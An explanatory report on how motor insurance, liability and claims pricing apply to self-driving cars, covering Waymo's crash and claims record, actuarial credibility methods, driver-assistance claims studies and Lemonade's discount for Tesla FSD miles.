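# Insurance and the adoption of self-driving cars: shared software faults and who pays for them

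## Motor insurance, liability and the self-driving car

Motor insurance pays for the injuries and damage that cars cause. Most countries require drivers or owners to buy at least third-party liability cover, which pays people harmed by the insured vehicle. Insurers price this cover using long records of how people drive. They have no human driver to rate in a self-driving car, because an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving under stated conditions without human supervision. One company may run the same software in thousands of cars. These differences change who is at fault in a crash, who buys the insurance, and how one car's losses relate to another's.

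### How an insurer sets a premium

An insurer starts from two numbers. Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured car-year or per mile driven, and claim severity is the average cost of one claim. Multiplied together they give the expected cost of claims. The insurer then adds its expenses and a margin for the risk that the year turns out worse than expected:

premium = (claim frequency × claim severity) + expenses + risk margin

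Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in every 100 cars produce a claim each year and the average claim costs $6,000. The expected cost is 0.05 × $6,000 = $300 per car. Adding $90 for staff, commission and claims handling and $20 for risk brings the premium to $410. If a safer car halved the frequency of claims but cost more to repair, raising the average claim to $8,000, the expected cost would fall only to $200. Higher repair costs are a real concern. In October 2025, Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* put the average American repair at more than $4,700, up over 96% since 2009, and linked part of the rise to the sensors, cameras and chips in newer cars.

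The risk margin can stay small because insurers pool many drivers. If each driver has a 5% chance of one claim in a year, a pool of 100 drivers expects 5 claims, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.2, or 44% of the expected number. An insurer that small could easily have a ruinous year. A pool of 100,000 drivers expects 5,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 69, or 1.4%. Claims also differ in cost, so the yearly total cost varies somewhat more than this, but its relative spread still shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of drivers.

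Motor insurance depends on crashes being independent, meaning that one driver's crash does not make another's more likely. Crashes by human drivers are nearly independent. Icy roads can cause many crashes in one region on the same day, but a driver who misjudges a bend in Ohio does not change the chance of a crash in Texas.

Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, have applied this method to driverless fleets. Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, write a fleet's total loss as L = S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N, where N is the number of claims and each S is the cost of one claim. They assume that claims are independent, but warn that this assumption may fail because a fleet has, in principle, only one driver.

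### A crash between two human drivers

Anna runs a red light in an American city and hits Ben's car. Ben breaks a wrist, which costs him $15,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and his car needs $5,000 of repairs. In most American states, his right to compensation depends on whether Anna was negligent, meaning that she failed to take the care a reasonable and prudent person would take, and running a red light is a very clear example of such a failure.

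If Ben bought collision cover, his own insurer can pay the garage within days, minus his deductible. He claims for his wrist injury on Anna's third-party liability cover. A claims handler at her insurer reads the police report, looks at photographs, speaks to witnesses and assigns each driver a percentage of the blame. If Ben was speeding and bears 20% of the blame, most states would cut his injury payment by a fifth, to $12,000. Some would give him nothing, because they bar a partly negligent claimant from recovering damages.

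Ben's insurer now asks Anna's insurer for the $5,000 it spent on the repairs and gets back $4,000. It is using its right of recourse, which lets whoever paid the victim recover the money from the party responsible. Lawyers call this subrogation when an insurer takes over the claim of the victim or of its own policyholder. The two insurers rarely need a judge, because both know roughly what a court would decide from decades of similar cases. Otuteye and colleagues describe insurers as a proxy for the courts in such disputes. Anna will probably pay a higher premium next year. If Ben's losses had exceeded her policy limit, she would owe the rest herself.

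If Anna instead braked in time but her brakes failed, Ben, or an insurer that has paid him, may have a claim in product liability, which is a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defect in its product. Distributors and sellers can also be liable. The claim may rest on negligence, such as careless design, or on strict liability, which requires no proof that anyone was careless. Under strict liability, Ben would still have to prove that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused the crash, which usually requires engineers. Few motor claims today are product liability claims. Buchanan and Myers (2023), insurance lawyers at Covington & Burling, say this is because the American road safety regulator has attributed 94% of crashes to driver error.

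Insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large or combined losses, so that a hailstorm over one city does not bankrupt the company that covers most of the cars there. Some large organisations, such as bus companies, use self-insurance, which means they pay losses from their own funds instead of buying an ordinary policy. Where the law makes insurance compulsory, they need a regulator's permission to do this.

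### The same crash with software driving

If a driverless taxi runs the red light instead of Anna, and Ben breaks the same wrist, there is no driver to blame.

Ben's claim is now against a company, and perhaps several. The taxi operator, the developer of the driving system, the carmaker and a sensor supplier may all have contributed to the error, though in some fleets one firm fills most of these roles. Otuteye and colleagues point out that such a firm is responsible for both prudent driving, which the law has so far assigned to the driver, and sound design and maintenance, which it has assigned to the maker.

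Lawyers and actuaries have somewhat different expectations of how claims will be decided. Otuteye and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that negligence will extend to the software. A claims handler would ask whether the car moved as a careful driver would have moved it, and running a red light would be negligent whether a person or software was driving. They expect product liability to be reserved for rare, very expensive cases. Buchanan and Myers find it awkward to apply driver fault to machine decisions and expect product claims to become more important. Both views can be right, because a death may well justify an inquiry into source code when a dented door would not, and insurers worry most about large claims.

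The buyer of the insurance also changes, from a private driver to a fleet operator. A private driver's premium depends on accident history and traffic offences, and a fleet operator has neither in the usual sense. Otuteye and colleagues instead estimate a fleet's injury claims from its mileage. They divide the miles it will drive by the miles per collision, then multiply by the share of collisions in which the fleet bears some blame and by the chance that such a case involves an injury. In another invented example, a fleet that drives 30 million miles, with one collision every 150,000 miles, some blame in 30% of collisions and an injury in 20% of those, should expect 200 collisions and 12 injury claims.

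The estimated cost of each claim starts from the figure for ordinary commercial vehicles and is adjusted for speed, number of passengers, hours of operation and other differences. The speed adjustment is the square of the ratio of average speeds, so a fleet that averages 20 miles an hour where commercial vehicles average 25 gets a factor of 0.64. If that were the only adjustment, a typical $50,000 injury claim would become $32,000, and the fleet's expected injury cost would be $384,000, or about 1.3 cents a mile. The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate because developers keep changing the software, and last year's collisions may involve a system that no longer exists.

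The final difficulty is access to evidence. After the human crash, both insurers worked from much the same police report and witness statements. A driverless car records the junction, the signal and its own speed in far more detail, but the recording belongs to a company that may have to pay. Private cars with advanced systems raise the same difficulty. Axios, citing a report by the data firm S&P Global Mobility, called access to vehicle data one of the biggest hurdles to insuring automated vehicles, because carmakers control the logs and no general rule obliges them to share them. Brett Odom of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade body, argued in the Axios article that the car's owner should decide who sees the logs.

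### Driver assistance, private self-driving and robotaxis

People use "self-driving" for products that the law treats very differently. The usual classification is a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Insurance questions mainly concern Levels 2 to 4.

Level 2 driver assistance steers and brakes, but the human remains the driver and must watch the road. Many cars with hands-free steering are Level 2. Telemetry, a forecasting firm cited by Axios, expects more than half of new American cars to offer hands-free driving by 2028, though this does not mean they will be driverless. At Level 3 the system drives in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the human may look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4 the system does not need a human to take over within its permitted area and conditions. A robotaxi fleet consists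 of Level 4 cars for hire, run by one operator and usually on the same software release.

| | Who drives | Who is likely to be at fault | Who usually buys the cover | Who holds the driving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car with driver assistance | The human | The human, for negligence | The owner | The carmaker |
| Private car that drives itself under some conditions | The system in those conditions, otherwise the human | Depends on which of them was driving | The owner | The carmaker |
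| Robotaxi fleet | The system | The operator or the developer, often one company | The operator, which may self-insure part of the loss | The operator or the developer |

The cases in the middle row are the hardest for claims handlers. A car may hand control back to the driver a few seconds before an impact, and whether Ben has a claim against a careless person or against a company then depends on the logs. Some carmakers have started selling insurance themselves, including Tesla in 2019 and General Motors in 2022, both of which cited the data their cars produce. Buchanan and Myers note that when the insurer and the carmaker are the same firm, there is in theory nobody left for the insurer to sue to recover what it paid out, so the loss stays with the carmaker.

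### The size of driverless fleets in late 2026

The largest American operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service reached 14 American cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By its own count, Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Waymo, 2026). By March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). Waymo also reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

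California's regulator publishes more detailed numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026 and drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. Those empty miles still matter for insurance because a car with no passengers to injure can hit a cyclist.

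In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and more than 390 million (some 240 million miles) in all by the end of October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. This total is not directly comparable with Waymo's because it may include kilometres driven with a safety driver aboard. Apollo Go counts 30 cities worldwide in its footprint, including London and Hong Kong, where it was still testing.

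Europe is behind both. *Why Your Next Car Won't Drive Itself*, by the German insurer Allianz, reports that Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA runs a pilot of 280 vehicles in Hamburg. Kirstaedter's *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* reports that those cars still carried safety drivers in August 2026, when Waymo announced a public service in Munich for late 2027.

These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of millions of cars that people drive themselves, but they are geographically concentrated. Allianz puts the driverless share of ride-hail trips in San Francisco at one in four. Driverless private cars are further off. The same article cites a World Economic Forum projection that only 4% of new personal cars sold in 2035 will have Level 4 capability. A fleet can keep to streets its developer has tested, while a private buyer expects the car to work anywhere.

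### Three questions for insurers

Insurers could speed the adoption of self-driving cars through lower premiums, since a system that causes fewer or cheaper claims should cost less to insure. How much influence they have depends on whether the claims evidence is good enough to set prices from, and on who receives the discount. For some years, that will more often be a fleet operator than a family choosing a car.

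Anna's mistake at the red light was hers alone, but if a software release misreads a certain kind of signal, every car running that release can make the same mistake. An insurer cannot average out this error by adding more of those cars to the pool.

The American insurer Travelers, in a 2021 white paper that Buchanan and Myers summarise, wants motor insurers to pay victims first and then recover the money from manufacturers. It argues that a system built on product liability alone would push people into long, complex lawsuits over minor collisions. Travelers sells motor insurance and so has an interest in this arrangement, but its point about minor collisions still holds. Several legal scholars would rather have manufacturers fund compensation directly, so that the cost of crashes falls immediately on the firms able to prevent them. Legislatures in Europe and Asia have made their own choices,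 so who pays for an injury like Ben's can depend on the country where it happened.

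## Do self-driving cars produce fewer insurance claims?

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer crashes and liability claims per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Several methods of comparison give this result, but almost all the evidence is about Waymo's cars and how often claims happen. Very little is public about what the claims cost.

### Crashes that a person would report to the police

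The fullest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts from the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. These reports are hard to compare with human crash records because, until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report to the police only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many do not report even these. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

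The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped 239 of these because the automated driving system was not driving, the car was off the public road or no real crash had happened, and two more that had no description. They read the company's account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, leaving aside damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

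Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the screening. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human one, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would put it 88% below. The unscreened comparison is unfair because human drivers do not report scratched bumpers, but anyone can produce it from the public file. To check their judgement, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal records and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and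 16% of those marked "no".

The cities differ a good deal:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the local human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse there. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes, and the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58% when accounting for chance alone. The comparison may understate the reduction, because the human rate covers Oakland and other surrounding areas while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Waymo adjusts its own human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since denser districts have more crashes. On that basis, it reports 90%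 fewer injury crashes in San Francisco through June 2026. The injury crash rates in Teoh et al. imply a 76% reduction there, based on only five Waymo crashes.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody aboard. An empty car has no passengers to injure, so the injury rate falls even if the driving is no better. A liability insurer still saves money on those miles, but the saving per passenger trip is smaller because the cars have to drive empty between riders.

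### From crashes to liability claims

A third-party liability insurer pays only for crashes in which its customer is legally responsible. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of Waymo's 64 crashes. In 13 of those, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, and that driver's insurer would normally pay. One crash can also lead to several claims, such as one for a damaged car and one for each injured person.

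If the software is seldom at fault, its advantage over human drivers should be larger in liability claims than in crashes. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this with claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have been expected to produce 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The driverless cars therefore had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

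Newer equipment explains little of the gap. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road and have features, such as automatic emergency braking, that a human driver can also buy. But when Swiss Re compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

These percentages cover only the number of liability claims, so they don't measure savings on the whole insurance bill. They leave out the cost of each claim and damage to the fleet's own cars, which the operator must insure separately or pay for itself.

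### How much two claims can prove

Two is a very small number, and with slightly different luck it could have been one or five. Actuaries usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet should produce m claims on average, the chance that it actually produces k is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The exact 95% interval for m, the true average, runs from 0.24 to 7.2 claims. At the lower end, the fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of producing two or more claims, and at the upper end, only a 2.5% chance of producing two or fewer. Dividing both ends by the 26 claims expected at the human rate puts Waymo's injury claim rate at about 1% to 28% of that rate, a reduction of about 72% to 99%.

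| Measure | Driverless miles (millions) | Observed | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Injury crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Property damage claims (Waymo and Swiss Re) | 25.3 | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Injury claims (Waymo and Swiss Re) | 25.3 | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |
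| Crashes with serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 | about 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these results, since even the smallest reduction in every interval is large. But the intervals account only for chance, not for a badly chosen benchmark or missing claims. They also assume that claims are independent, which would not hold if every car shared a fault.

Some claims may be missing, because injured people can take months or years to file them. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the study. If two more had later been filed for the same miles, the reduction would still have been large, at 85%, with an interval from 61% to 96%.

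More recent claims data would help far more than further analysis of these 11 claims. Waymo mentions no later claims study on its safety page, although its driverless mileage has grown more than tenfold. If the injury claim rate had stayed the same, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 21 injury claims, compared with about 279 for human drivers, and the interval would have narrowed to 88%–95%.

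### When actuaries treat a record as credible

An insurer has to decide how far a customer's own record should move the price away from the one it charges similar customers. Actuaries call the weight they give that record its credibility, Z, which runs from 0 to 1:

estimated claim rate = Z × the customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × the rate for similar customers

A traditional American rule gives a record full weight once it contains 1,082 claims. At that size, the number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its true average, because (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,082. A smaller record with n claims gets a weight of √(n ÷ 1,082).

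The rule gives two injury claims a weight of only 0.04, so an actuary who applied it mechanically would expect about 25 injury claims from Waymo over the same distance instead of 26, a reduction of 4%. The nine property claims would justify a reduction of 8%. At the claim rates in the Swiss Re study, Waymo would need to drive about 3 billion miles to reach 1,082 property claims and nearly 14 billion to reach 1,082 injury claims. The rule is perverse here, because a safer fleet has fewer claims and so takes longer to qualify for a discount.

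A method that the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published in 1967 suits the problem better. It accounts for how much the customers in a group really differ from one another. In a simple version, Z = E ÷ (E + K), where E is the number of claims expected at the ordinary rate. K is large if the actuary believes customers are similar and small if they may differ widely.

Suppose the actuary thinks a fleet's true claim rate typically differs from the human rate by about 10%. Then K is 100, the weight is 0.21, and Waymo's two injury claims justify a 19% reduction. If the actuary thinks fleets typically differ by 50%, K is 4, the weight is 0.87, and the same two claims justify an 80% reduction. The wider assumption seems more reasonable, because a new kind of driver could be much better or much worse than a person. But actuaries have almost no other fleets from which to estimate K, so two competent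 insurers could quote very different prices from the same record.

### Deaths need far more miles

Deaths produce some of the largest claims, and they are too rare to count quickly. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer. They used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rate × n). To be 95% confident that the cars are safer than the average, this chance must fall to 5%:

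n = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

That figure assumes nobody dies. By the same reasoning, one death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below average, would take about 8.8 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers would have about 96 deaths.

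Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, and the miles its Californian cars drove in the following quarter take the total past Kalra and Paddock's minimum distance. The national average they used is not an ideal benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways and country roads. In the urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have been in 1.1 fatal crashes during the study's 50 million miles. They were in none, but that would happen by chance a third of the time even if their fatal crash rate were the same as human drivers'.

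At the human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries and come to about three such crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce deaths would be strong if none of the three was fatal, but weak if all three were, since a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

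### One company, a few cities and changing software

Waymo helped to produce the claims study and has an interest in its result. IIHS does not share that interest, but its researchers relied on mileage data that Waymo chose to publish and on crash descriptions written by the companies, nearly all with some details blacked out. Still, company influence is unlikely to account for a difference this large, because Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the regulator, which can investigate gaps. Waymo also publishes the files behind its figures so that others can repeat the calculations.

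Waymo's choice of where its cars drive matters more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this difference because nobody publishes how many miles people drive on roads with each speed limit in the cities studied. None of the cities in these comparisons gets much snow, so an underwriter quoting for Waymo's planned service in Munich would have little evidence about winter driving there.

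The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk, tired and distracted ones, which is appropriate for judging whether Waymo's cars make a city's roads safer. A commercial insurer may want to know how the cars compare with sober professional drivers, but Waymo points out that no public data allow a comparison with taxis or human ride-hailing.

The software keeps changing, so an average over past releases cannot rule out a fault in the next one. Waymo drove 80% of the study's miles in 2024. Its crash rate that year was 1.18 per million miles, down from 1.75 in 2023, but the fall could be chance because there were only 16 crashes in 2023.

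Other companies have no published rate. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% of Waymo's crashes. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can turn those 41 crashes into a rate. Waymo's results therefore do not show how the industry as a whole performs, especially since companies with better results have more reason to publish their mileage.

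### What insurers want to see

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members write about half of American motor insurance, thinks insurers need more than crash counts before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones. NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs, the motoring journalist Washington (2026) reported in July in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

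NAMIC had already made part of this argument to Congress. Its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), written for a Senate hearing in February, supported the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report their total mileage as well as their crashes. It also referred to "legitimate questions" about how complete and reliable industry-reported data are. Since 2019, NAMIC's principles have called for insurers to have crash data they can use for underwriting and rating. Better data would also help its members compete for the business.

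Nobody seems to have answered NAMIC point by point, but Waymo and its partners have addressed some of its points. On whether it has driven far enough, Waymo argues that large differences take fewer miles to establish than small ones, and the intervals above support this. Some insurers already find the claims evidence persuasive. Chris Moore of Apollo ibott, a syndicate in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, called the Swiss Re study's result "a staggering benchmark" in Waymo's announcement of the study.

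These replies deal with frequency. NAMIC's point about cost remains largely unanswered, and there are two reasons to take it seriously.

Ben Gardner, a lawyer at the firm Shoosmiths, told Garlick in *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure* that the cost of repairing sensors and cameras might cancel out the benefit of fewer accidents. This looks unlikely for liability claims. If property claims fall by 88%, the average claim would have to cost more than eight times as much before the total rose. Most of the expensive hardware is also on the insured car, which liability cover does not pay to repair. Gardner's concern applies much more to cover for the fleet's own cars. Teoh and colleagues deliberately ignored sensor damage when they decided which crashes to count, so many of the minor collisions they excluded could still have led to large repair bills.

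The other reason is the size of American jury awards. An underwriter warned in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts. A "nuclear verdict" is an insurance term for an exceptionally large award. As an invented example, 26 ordinary injury claims at $50,000 each would cost $1.3 million, but two claims would cost far more if a jury awarded $10 million for one of them. The Swiss Re comparison counts claims, so it cannot show whether liability losses have fallen. Even if it included costs, two open claims would be far too few to estimate an average.

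### Driver assistance has a different record

The Waymo results do not apply to driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise. IIHS explains that supervising brings its own risks, because the work is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much.

There is much more claims evidence on these cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, collects data from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. HLDI distinguishes crash avoidance features, which warn or brake in an emergency, from partial automation, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead as long as the driver leaves it on.

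Crash avoidance features reduce claims. HLDI's study of Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023 compared six bundles of features and four separate systems, and found that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated them, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). The largest reduction in claims was 39%. But the average cost per claim rose, which CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) attributes partly to the cost of replacing sensors and partly to the disappearance of cheap, low-speed claims.

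Preventing small claims can raise severity, the average cost per claim, even when no claim becomes more expensive. Suppose a group of cars produces eight claims of $2,000 and two of $20,000, which average $5,600. If automatic braking prevents four of the small ones, the average rises to $8,000. Claim frequency falls by 40%, but the insurer's total cost falls by only 14%. A robotaxi insurer could see the same pattern, which is another reason not to cut premiums by as much as claim frequency falls.

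HLDI has found no clear extra benefit from partial automation, in work summarised by IIHS (2024). Property damage liability claims were 8% lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and adding Nissan's lane-centring system, ProPILOT Assist, produced no further reduction. For 2013–17 BMW and Mini cars, these claims were 13% lower with warning and braking, and 25% lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Adding BMW's partial automation produced no statistically significant further reduction.

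The claims records do not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, or on what kind of road the crash happened, so thousands of minor car park crashes could hide a benefit on fast roads. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 states but did not find clear evidence of one. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for those with only warning and braking. But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. It was also greatest in the dark, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights.

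The cars in these studies are now old, and newer systems may do better, but recent crashes are not encouraging. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* examined two fatal collisions, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in its hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), the board concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

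## How insurers could speed adoption, and what limits them

Insurers already charge more for risky driving, and most places require drivers to have insurance. If software crashes less often than people do, insurers could move drivers towards it without any new law. In the strongest version of this argument, insurers would charge less for the miles that software drives, charge more to people who keep driving themselves, and eventually refuse some kinds of cover or sell it only on conditions. Nobody would have to coordinate this, because an insurer that identifies safer customers can undercut its rivals, and rivals that don't respond would be left with the customers who crash more often.

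Only the first part has clearly begun, on a small scale. It began with driver assistance, which has a weaker claims record than self-driving cars.

### Half-price miles

An insurer can discount automated miles only if it knows which miles the software drove. Lemonade, an American online insurer, got that information from Tesla and announced its Autonomous Car policy in January 2026. The policy cuts the per-mile rate by about 50% whenever Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on. Despite the names of the policy and the software, FSD is Level 2 driver assistance, which a human must supervise. In Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*, Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, attributes the discount to the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology", not to the technology driving by itself.

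Lemonade charges a fixed base rate plus a few cents per mile, with separate per-mile prices for driving with FSD on and off. Customers let Lemonade connect to the car through Tesla's Fleet API, a data link for outside companies, so the car can report which miles it drove with FSD on without an extra device. Lemonade requires no minimum FSD use and handles claims the same way whether or not the system was on.

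Lemonade also considers the car's software version and sensors, and has promised lower prices as FSD improves. The full discount requires Tesla's Hardware 4 or newer. Older cars running FSD v14 Lite get 30% off in Arizona, Colorado and Tennessee, according to the stock news site Kavout.

The policy started in Arizona and Oregon. Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to state legislators, reports that the policy had reached Indiana and Colorado by the summer. By November it was on sale in six states, while Lemonade was selling ordinary car insurance in 14 (Lemonade, 2026).

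Tesla also sells insurance, and its FSD discount is smaller. In January 2026 the discount was up to 10% on certain coverages, and customers had to use FSD for at least half of their miles to get the full amount. Grieve's *This Auto Insurer Is Offering a ‘50% Discount’ to Customers* describes a different method in mid-2026, in which Tesla gives FSD miles a perfect 100 in the safety score that helps set a customer's premium.

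Other insurers have mostly held back. The American insurer Progressive warns customers that self-driving cars are unlikely to lower rates and could raise them because of repair costs (Dorn, 2025, *Self-driving cars*). In Finland, the transport agency recognised a Dutch approval of Tesla's system in November 2026. Moottori covered the news under the headline *Vakuutusyhtiötä ei kiinnosta, onko sinulla Teslan uusi järjestelmä käytössä* (2026), meaning that the insurer does not care whether a driver has the system on.

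### Does the evidence support 50%?

Lemonade cites Tesla's reported figures of 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer on other roads. These figures are consistent if highways account for about 22% of the crashes in the comparison (0.22 × 14% + 0.78 × 63% ≈ 52%). They support a discount of about half only for a typical mix of roads. A customer who used FSD only on highways would still pay half price, though FSD reduces crashes there by only 14%. For every $100 of crash costs the insurer expected from those miles under manual driving, it would collect $50 and pay out $86. Lemonade has the data to fix this by charging different rates on different roads.

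A harder problem is that drivers choose when to turn FSD on. If they use it in good weather and take over at awkward junctions, FSD miles will look safer than manual miles even if the software doesn't make driving safer. Grieve cites a Reuters report in which outside analysts estimated that FSD Teslas go about three times as many miles between crashes as typical cars, not the ten times that Tesla had advertised. For its own cars, Tesla had counted crashes severe enough to set off airbags, but for other cars it had counted crashes that only needed a tow truck. Three times as many miles between crashes would mean 67% fewer crashes per mile, more than enough for a 50% discount. But typical cars are older than Teslas and have different drivers. The claims studies of older Nissan and BMW systems found no clear benefit from partial automation once a car had good emergency braking.

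Lemonade could settle much of this with its own records, because it insures the same customers with FSD on and off. Suppose manual driving produces one claim every 200,000 miles. If about 3,300 customers each drove 6,000 miles with FSD in a year, they would cover 20 million miles, and the insurer would expect 100 claims at the manual rate. If it received 50, the estimated reduction would be 50%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 63%. The comparison would still need adjusting for road and weather, but it would be far better than anything now public.

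Wininger gave no details of the data that Tesla supplied but said that neither company pays the other, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* (2026). Lemonade's highlights for the third quarter of 2026 don't include a claim rate for FSD miles either. They report that car premiums grew by 63% in a year, which may be due more to expansion into new states than to Tesla owners.

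Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies self-driving cars, told Grieve that the discount is marketing. A shop can put an $8 price on a box of cereal, charge the usual $4 and call it half price. Lemonade's chief business officer, Maya Prosor, described the discount to Grieve as a long-term investment in acquiring customers. Her account is partly compatible with Smith's, since a company can believe its discount is roughly right and still accept losses on it for a while. Either way, the discount is poor evidence that FSD halves claims.

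### What a driver saves

The discount applies only to the part of the premium that varies with mileage. If V is that part, d the discount and a the share of miles that the software drives:

annual saving = d × a × V

Suppose an annual premium is $2,000, of which $1,400 varies with miles. Halving the rate on half the miles saves 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,400 = $350 a year, and halving it on every mile saves $700. FSD still cost $99 a month, or $1,188 a year, in October 2026, so the insurance saving would not cover the software even if the owner never drove manually.

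Grieve found that one Arizona customer's actual prices were a base premium of $98.64, plus about 10 cents per manual mile and 5 cents per FSD mile. If the base premium is monthly, as Lemonade's usually is, a customer who drove 12,000 miles in a year without FSD would pay about $2,384 that year.

| Policy | Premium without FSD | Saving with FSD on half the miles | Saving with FSD on all miles |
|---|---|---|---|
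| Invented example | $2,000 | $350 (17.5%) | $700 (35%) |
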